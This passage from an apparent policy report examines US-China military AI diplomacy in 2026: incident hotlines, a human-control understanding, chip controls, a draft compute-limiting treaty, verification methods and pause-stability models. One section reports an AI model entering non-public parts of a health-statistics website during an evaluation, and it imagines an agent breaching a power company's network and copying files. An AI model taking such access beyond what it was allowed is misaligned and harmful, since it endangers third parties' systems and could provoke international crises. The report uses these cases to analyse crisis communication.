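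The party has doubts about its officers. For about a decade, official military writing has used the term "five incapables" for what some commanders cannot do: judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Software that proposes a plan could help with most of these. It could also let leaders in Beijing see what a distant brigade is doing and give it orders directly. The party also worries about officers' loyalty. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior general.

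Many Chinese military experts distrust military AI. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed 64 Chinese-language journal articles whose authors worried about unreliable systems, vulnerable networks and a shortage of good military data. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has no combat footage comparable to Ukraine's millions of frames of video. It can train models on data from exercises, but those include only situations the planners thought of.

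Leaders who distrust their officers have a reason to let software check or replace the officers' judgment, but officers who distrust the software want to be free to ignore it. The party also has a reason to side with the officers, because when a weapon does something unexpected, the party has lost control of it too.

Suppose a Chinese commander's software estimates that an American strike is probably six hours away and recommends dispersing his missile launchers. He suspects that it has mistaken an exercise for preparations. If he overrules it and the strike comes, investigators will ask why he ignored a system his superiors had approved. If he follows it and the moving launchers alarm the Americans, he can blame the software. In an army with frequent purges, he may well follow it. A rule requiring a human decision would then be weakest where officers have the most to fear. No public evidence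 shows how PLA officers behave in such cases, but Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits specify which decisions must stay with people.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already said this about their own arsenals, but China had not. Both governments included the statement in their written accounts of the meeting.

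The statement has no inspections, and they would be hard to design because neither country would let the other examine its nuclear command system. It also covers only the final decision. A leader with eight minutes to respond to a warning could make that decision himself while relying entirely on software to determine whether missiles were coming. VRYAN, the KGB's model, never had authority to launch anything, but it was still dangerous because leaders might believe its output.

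Still, both countries probably gave up little by keeping the promise. A government gains hardly anything by letting a machine start a nuclear war, whatever its rival does, so this is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Making the promise publicly gives each side slightly more reason to believe that the other agrees.

### A dialogue and a channel

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026. The two sides kept chip export controls out of that discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Four days later, a New York Times reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the two countries had agreed to an AI safety hotline. The spokesman referred the reporter to the relevant department (Yicai, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线*, 2026).

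China confirmed the agreement that weekend, after Xi's state visit to Washington. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today reprinted in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), says nearly the same but calls the technology "super intelligence" and reports that the two leaders agreed to use that term, although the Chinese text uses "AI".

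According to China's list, the two armed forces will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum may matter more for military AI than the incident channel. Bessent described the channel as a way for each government to report serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A naval drone that enters the wrong waters might not count as such an incident. Bessent worked out the idea with Vice Premier He Lifeng, who handles the economy, and neither man commands military forces.

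### What Bessent says the presidents agreed in November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, quotes him describing the understanding in three ways with different meanings. The table applies each to the white van from the start of this report and to two other cases.

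| Bessent's wording | An officer approves a strike on the van | A drone picks its own target during a war | Software orders the first missiles of a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans "always" involved in any military decision that AI makes | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |
| No autonomy for "major military actions" | Allowed | Allowed, unless one strike is major | Forbidden |
| No "major military operation" launched without a human | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

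All three wordings forbid software from starting a war, which no government seems to want it to do. Only the broadest would restrict something armies are already trying, and even that depends on what counts as human involvement. A commander who releases a drone into a valley has been involved in what it does there. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether approving a whole operation would be enough or whether someone would have to confirm each attack, and Washington has not answered. If approving the operation is enough, President Trump's order alone would have made the opening assault on Iran, with its thousand targets, compliant.

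The narrower versions depend on the definition of "major", which could refer to the number of weapons, the expected deaths, the target or the risk of escalation. Using a single drone to sink a Chinese patrol boat near Taiwan would be a small operation by number of weapons but a very large one by risk of escalation.

The understanding also does not appear in any written statement from the talks, VOA reported. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the account from Chinese state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence on AI, which says that the two countries should work together against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Unlike Bessent's version, it presents this as something Xi said the countries should do, not something they agreed to, and it does not mention armies. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language account has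 no military promise either, but it reports that Trump listed super intelligence, along with energy and farm products, as an area for more cooperation.

Xi had already used the phrase "under human control" at the White House in September, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) shows. Perhaps he repeated his usual line, Trump agreed, and Bessent made the exchange sound more specific than it was. Or the two presidents may have discussed military operations, and Beijing preferred not to put a limit on the PLA in writing. China does not appear to have denied Bessent's account, which slightly favours the second explanation, though a government might also choose not to correct an inaccurate account that flatters it.

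The two governments have described the same summit differently before. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the official accounts of their May meeting in Beijing and finds a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which both claimed stability but meant different things by it. Such ambiguity can help two leaders part on good terms, but it is much less useful to an officer who needs to know whether a weapon is permitted.

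Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has said how it would monitor compliance. In the game between A and B, the chance of catching a cheater would be close to zero, so the promise can hold only where neither side wants to break it. The two sides probably wouldn't want to break it when starting a war, but they are more likely to want to when responding to an attack, because incoming missiles leave only a few minutes to act and a fully automatic counter-attack might save the launchers.

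### Whether the channel works yet

A few days before the Shenzhen summit, VOA relayed a Reuters report that the incident mechanism was not yet operational. People briefed on the preparations said the two governments had so far relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said the two sides would use the meetings in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other. Neither of Xinhua's accounts mentions the mechanism, and there seems to have been no announcement by early December that it was running.

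Much of the design is also unspecified. Berkowitz noted in September 2026 that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

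Some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The real link between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963, was a teletype, because written messages leave less room for mistranslation. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Washington used the link to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to help, and were not joining the war. An AI hotline would have to explain events that are much harder to see than those aircraft, which were visible to the Soviet Union.

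### An intruder in the power grid

Accidents of this sort have already happened. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of a website that publishes Australian health statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche asked how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

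Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a research task about electricity demand. The agent finds a weakness in a contractor's website, follows it into the network of a power company in southern China, and copies files that show how substations connect. Chinese security staff notice the intrusion and see that the traffic comes from American data centres. Someone planning to black out the region would want these files, and an American carrier group happens to be exercising near Taiwan that week.

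The Chinese government now has to judge whether this is an attack. In a hypothetical set of 100 intrusions that look like this one, 60 are deliberate and 40 are accidental. Washington sends a message saying the intrusion was an accident. It would do this after perhaps 36 of the 40 accidents, but it might also do so in 36 of the 60 deliberate cases, because an attacking government would find the message useful too. Half of those 72 messages would accompany attacks, so the Chinese officials who receive one can only lower their estimate of the chance of an attack from 60 percent to 50.

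The message would be more convincing if it were harder to fake. Washington could send the agent's full activity log, including its activity on two machines that the Chinese staff had not yet found, and give the exact minute when the company would shut the agent down. An attacker who sent this information would lose its hidden access. If Washington would send it after 32 of the 40 accidents but only 6 of the 60 attacks, then only 6 of the 38 messages would follow an attack, so receiving one would lower the chance of an attack to about 16 percent.

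A hotline makes either message possible, and a call within an hour could stop Chinese commanders from preparing a response. But a hotline cannot detect an intrusion. If the company has not noticed what its agent is doing, the US government has nothing to report, and the first call would have to come from Beijing. That call would reveal that China had found the intrusion, which China would want to keep secret if the intrusion were hostile. Sharing a full log would show Chinese engineers how a leading American agent finds its way into networks. Inspectors of military sites face a similar trade-off between proof and secrecy.

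An AI crisis channel also depends on someone answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing has often withheld military talks when it is angry, and it might do the same with an AI channel. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before any crisis. Officials who already know each other's names and have agreed on a format for logs would have a better chance of handling an emergency at short notice.

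### Chips and the supply-chain accord

The United States also took two measures meant to keep China behind in the week of the Shenzhen summit. On Sunday 15 November the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The signatories promise to act together against economic coercion and to stop the theft or smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Asked about it the next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings.

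That same Monday the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced AI chips. Washington has restricted their sale to China since 2022, partly to slow the PLA's modernisation. President Trump loosened the limits in December 2025 by allowing licensed sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip that is no longer the company's best. Bessent says it is still the most advanced chip China can buy, and that Chinese companies have ordered few while they try to develop their own.

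The November rules restrict remote access to chips. A Chinese company that cannot import chips can rent them in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip per hour, using 10,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $54 million, and no chip would enter China. Export rules that covered only shipments therefore left a large gap. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to closing it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

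These controls most affect military AI that needs a very large model, such as for analysing intelligence or planning a campaign. They do little to restrict a drone's target lock, which runs on a kind of small computer that Russian engineers can still obtain. Even for large models, the PLA can download one that a Chinese company has already trained, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it.

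Chip controls also differ from arms control in that only one side accepts a limit. They may give the United States more time, but they offer China no promise in return, and Chinese commentators told Asia Times (2026) that more restrictions would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. If the commentators are right, the controls will gradually lose their value as a concession Washington could offer. Bessent sees no conflict between the controls and the talks. He said the agreement on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models.

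### A start, or as far as it goes

Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the working-level mechanisms agreed in September as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the good relationship between Trump and Xi (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). That is a good reason to want them, because the Shenzhen meeting relied heavily on personal warmth. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. LaRoche called a hotline "a step in the right direction". A governance centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai wrote after the May summit that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising".

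Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told the news agency AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But he thinks the two governments could begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, and that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. That confidence could also make a treaty harder to reach, because a government that believes it is winning has less reason to accept equal limits.

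The two presidents also want different things from the talks. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Although Xi's words sound closer to arms control, China has been just as careful as the United States in Geneva to avoid a rule that would restrict its own weapons. Bessent, who did most to arrange the dialogue, said in New York on 10 November that the two countries "should harbor no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

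Chan is probably right about a treaty, at least while neither side can check what the other's software does. But the two governments could make the November understanding firmer without one by publishing the same sentence, as they did in 2024, and saying whether "major" includes a first strike on a ship or satellite. Liao wants them to work through concrete scenarios in which an AI error starts or prolongs a war, which would at least show them where their definitions differ. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

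## A treaty on AI development: what it would limit, how it could be checked and how long it could hold

Nothing Trump and Xi have agreed to would limit how capable a military AI system may become, and neither do existing AI laws. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature the same year, excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Both bodies had legal reasons for these limits, since the EU's treaties leave national security to member states and the Council of Europe's founding statute puts defence outside its work.

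The exemption matters most for general-purpose models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A defence ministry that uses as much computation to train a model only for its own forces has none of these duties. Even if Europe banned such training for civilian use, the ministry could continue training its models. A treaty meant to slow military AI would have to bind the governments that wrote these exemptions.

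### A draft treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California published the full text of a possible treaty. It would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every kind of thinking, until researchers know how to build it safely. The group thinks learning how could take decades.

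Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the amount of computation instead:

| Arithmetic operations in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
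| More than 10²³, as further training of an existing model | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would have forbidden it. Two rival proposals put the ban at 10²⁷, a thousand times the draft's limit, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

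The draft measures hardware in H100s, an Nvidia chip. Anyone with more than 16 of them, or the equivalent, would have to keep them at a site declared to the treaty's technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Sixteen would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, which is why the draft exempts smaller groups of chips. Governments would have 120 days to gather and register the larger groups. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models.

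Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared sites. For suspected secret sites, the draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But an executive council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a short-notice inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft partly compensates by protecting whistleblowers and letting both governments use their own satellites and spies.

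The draft treaty would also restrict research, which Scher and colleagues concede is normally a bad idea. Better methods have been reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²¹, too few to require reporting. The draft would therefore forbid or control work on more efficient training of general-purpose models and on faster AI chips. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this feasible.

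But models increasingly do AI research themselves, so monitoring human researchers will catch less of it. Scher and colleagues wanted AI development to stop before that point, because inspectors would otherwise have to monitor what existing models are doing as well as what companies are training. Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. A treaty signed now would probably need more intrusive inspections than the draft describes.

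A government that broke the rules would first face measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If it persisted, other members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the rest would promise not to retaliate. The same would apply to countries that had never signed. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would not count a training run as one. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. A major power seems unlikely to leave and also accept those terms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its weapons despite sanctions.

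### What the draft would mean for armies

The draft's limits bind governments as well as companies, with no military exemption, and a defence ministry would have to declare its large clusters. At sensitive sites, however, foreign inspectors could have less physical access and rely more on automated instruments. Scher and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to resist any monitoring, and worry that separate rules for such sites could look unfair.

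Most military AI now in use could continue under the treaty. Maven could keep recommending targets with its current language model. Drone guidance software would fall below every threshold, and an army could give an existing model a moderate amount of extra training on its own data. The treaty would limit how capable the next generation of intelligence and planning software becomes. It would not stop a government from lowering the score at which a person becomes a target, or from accepting more civilian deaths per strike.

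When the draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still wrote that the political will for it did not exist. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as a joint declaration, secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September would be one such step.

### Checking chips, buildings and workloads

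Inspectors would have to find the chips that already exist, track new ones from the factory, and check that chips at declared sites are not used for anything forbidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for existing chips to fail first.

New chips are the easiest to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could currently make leading AI chips in a secret factory.

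Older chips have already spread around the world. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Less is known about where the chips are. Epoch had located the buildings that hold about 15 percent of them, though it looked only for very large sites.

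Satellites can usually spot a data centre with 10,000 H100s or more, because it needs about 10 megawatts of power and a lot of cooling. Smaller ones look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and deliberate concealment makes sites of any size harder to find. If 16 chips take two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, 10,000 would take little more than a day, so a much smaller site could still break the draft's ban. Satellites can help to rule out enormous secret sites, but governments would also need sales records, informers and spies. Their intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers do.

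In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 methods of checking and enforcement. A "near-term" method needs engineering work but no basic research.

| Method | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Trade data and a chip registry | Shows who bought and holds the chips | Trade data ready, registry near-term |
| Site inspection | Counts the chips in a building and checks them against the register | Ready |
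| Power monitoring | Shows that a site is doing heavy computing | Ready as a rough guide, near-term for identifying AI |
| Workload classification | Uses power, network and chip data to recognise training | Ready if the operator cooperates, near-term if it may cheat |
| Location checks by software | Estimate where a chip is from the delay in its replies | Near-term |
| Meters on chips | Count the operations performed | Needs research |
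| Cryptographic records of training | Show how a developer trained a model | Need research |
| Joint locks | Let training start only when several governments approve | Speculative |

Inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone. Adding network and chip data helps, and in one test on cooperative systems, software recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy. If it made errors at the same rate on 1,000 declared jobs, 10 of them forbidden, it would flag nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 50 innocent ones. Inspectors could investigate 60 jobs, so the software would be useful even though most of its alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator trying to fool it.

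Inspectors could also limit the network connections between chips, because training currently needs faster connections than running a finished model does. New training methods that need less communication are making this limit less effective. If inspectors cannot tell what a declared site is doing, they can insist that it shut down, which makes known sites a much smaller problem than hidden ones.

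Meters on the chips could directly measure how much computation they perform. Current H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to stop an owner from cheating. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop reliable meters and another four years for chips that contain them to spread. If work had begun in April 2026, these chips would become common between late 2031 and 2034. By then chip-making may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to ensure that every factory installs the meters. Meters that can be broken might still be good enough if tampering leaves visible evidence, as it does with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

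This delay matters most for military sites, where openness creates the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. A meter that reported only the number of operations would reveal far less than an inspector could learn, but the parties would have to rely on inspectors for several years.

### Why a pause could become less stable

A pause can become harder to maintain over time, even if nobody cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research and keep installing chips. The later a country breaks the agreement, the more computing power it starts with and the less time it needs to catch up.

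In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader, and computing power doubles every six months. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, which at first accounts for 81 percent of its progress. As it approaches a leader that has stopped, it has less left to learn and slows down. In a simplified version with a constant speed of research, the catch-up time is

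lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is how much the follower initially gains from the leader for each unit it gains from its own research. If u is 3.9, the fraction comes to about 2, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to draw level.

The leader has 12 months to discover a secret programme that begins on the first day of the pause, but only 5.74 months if the programme begins at month 24.

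Two countries deciding whether to pause AI research face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly continues its research gets 3.2 if the other finds out too late. If the other finds out in time, it resumes its own research, and the cheater gets 1. If the chance of discovery in time is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is less than the 2.5 from cooperating once q exceeds about 32 percent. Inspectors could therefore deter a country with these payoffs even if they caught only one attempt in three in time.

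As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors must work harder to keep the chance of discovery at 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 points from a joint pause compared with a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring:

| Month when the secret advance starts | Months to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 |
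| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 |

The burden of deterring cheating reaches 1.5 points at month 18.9 of the pause, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than bear that burden.

How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. At half the original cost, it can last until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a secret programme to catch up. At double the cost, it cannot begin. At the original cost, it can last until month 18.9, or only until month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to respond after a discovery. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without learning anything from the leader. Two such countries could not sustain an agreement at the original cost of monitoring,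 but they could at half that cost.

Cooperation lasts longer, until month 25.5 in the main example, if the follower also agrees to match the leader's safety research, because this makes the pause more valuable to both. As another remedy, the draft treaty would let its council cap the yearly production of AI chips. In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks only because research capacity keeps growing, so a complete freeze on computing power would stop it from shrinking.

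All these dates are illustrative. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values governments place on survival and control, and takes several other inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Changing these inputs can change how events unfold as well as when. The same scenario implies an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At that risk, a leader that discovered cheating would at first rather stay paused than join a race, so its threat to resume would not be credible. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation becomes possible at month 6.1, but only until month 10.4.

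The model also leaves out false alarms and repeated renewals of the pause, and it has only two countries. Its most serious omission is the security that countries lose by letting inspectors in, since it includes only the resources that monitoring uses. If inspections also reduced each country's security by 0.3 points, only 1.2 points would be left to offset those resources, and the agreement would end at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the loss were above 0.64 points, the agreement would never begin. Inspecting military data centres could easily reduce a country's security more than inspecting civilian ones, so the need to inspect the sites that matter most to a treaty on military AI may prevent countries from agreeing to one.

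### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its own proposal for a long pause, called Plan A. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction, and the "least bad plan" they know of. They expect superintelligence by 2030 unless governments act. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also argues that racing to build superintelligence could lead to a third world war.

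Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as, at its most basic, "an arms control deal". ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary, gives a timetable in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop developing new models but keep using existing ones. Most other countries join them in a consortium by 2030. The members then let AI improve in stages, up to the level of the best human experts, and hold it there from 2035 to 2039 while researchers work on alignment. From 2040, if they can verify that superintelligence is safe, they allow it and gradually give AI control of public infrastructure and armed forces.

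During the delay, the members would publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. They would also deliberately give each side the ability to destroy the other's AI computers, much as the nuclear powers can destroy each other's cities. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls this "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction".

The planned five-year hold is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Publishing research might also make the countries more alike, which shortens the time to respond. But openness could make monitoring cheaper, and a country able to destroy the other's chips could punish cheating without winning a race. Gan concludes that cheaper monitoring, quicker responses and verified safety research would decide whether Plan A could last. The politics may be harder still, because Washington and Beijing would have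 to accept foreign checks on technology they regard as vital to their security, and keep accepting them through several changes of leadership. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls the plan "a wish list".

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Governments could also try to restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a country on the verge of superintelligence would threaten its rivals so severely that they would sabotage its work. The rivals might start by spying, then disrupt training runs with cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to try for a decisive lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction"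 and think the major powers are already in roughly that position.

A government can make this threat without a signed agreement, even if it distrusts everything its rival says. It might also work against countries that would never accept inspectors. The draft treaty relies on a similar threat as its last resort, and gathering chips at declared sites would make them easier to disable.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone would notice, whereas sabotage of an AI project has to come before the dangerous model exists, when outsiders can only guess how close it is. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a Chinese data centre is training such a model. If its estimates are sound and it always strikes at that level of confidence, three in ten strikes will hit a site that was not training one. China might retaliate whether or not the United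 States was right. If the United States waits for better evidence, it may act too late, and its spies might miss an advance that came from a new algorithm instead of a larger data centre.

Successful sabotage may also only delay a country's AI development. The country can repair its data centre, keep copies of its models elsewhere and build the next site underground. American and Israeli sabotage reportedly destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, but both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Deterrence by sabotage would be more stable if governments agreed which training runs would provoke an attack and let each other check that none were under way, but those arrangements would already make up much of a treaty.

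### The case against any pause

Some people would reject even a pause that inspectors could verify perfectly. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, dismiss the claim that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. If the danger is remote, a pause would delay new medicines and economic growth by years for very little benefit. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people must avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth.

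The draft treaty would reduce some of these losses by letting people continue to use existing models and letting researchers build specialised systems for medicine or science. Scher and colleagues still concede that the world would lose some useful AI and the United States would lose its lead. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify these losses. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38 percent of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. That is a reason to take the danger seriously, but these are opinions about something that has never happened. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million could agree that a 10 percent chance would justify the treaty and still oppose it.

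Delay is also risky for people who are undecided. Developers cannot tell in advance which model will be dangerous. There are more chips to find each year, and training methods keep improving. A government that waits for clear proof may no longer be able to check whether others are complying with an agreement.

Another objection is that a treaty could help governments oppress people. Officials would track chips, examine training code and interview researchers, and some would use these powers for other purposes. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. This is a serious danger, but the monitoring could still do harm, especially in a country that already uses AI to watch its citizens. The draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum, but the governments they expose would have to honour those promises.

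Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, are more cautious. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing AI outweigh the costs, partly because governments might regulate it badly. They propose that governments decide in advance which signs of automated AI research should lead companies to move resources to safer work. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain time and bargaining power.

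Gan's example gives this last idea mixed support. If the follower learned from the leader at half the rate, it would take 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. But if the leader could expect 55 percent of the control after a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 10.8. A larger American lead could leave more time to respond to Chinese cheating but also make China less willing to agree.

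In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments on a proposed slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). By then, concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). They met that month but set no limit on training. Fist et al. and Scher et al. disagree about how much to slow AI, but both want governments to develop verification technology now. Developing it would not commit anyone to a pause.
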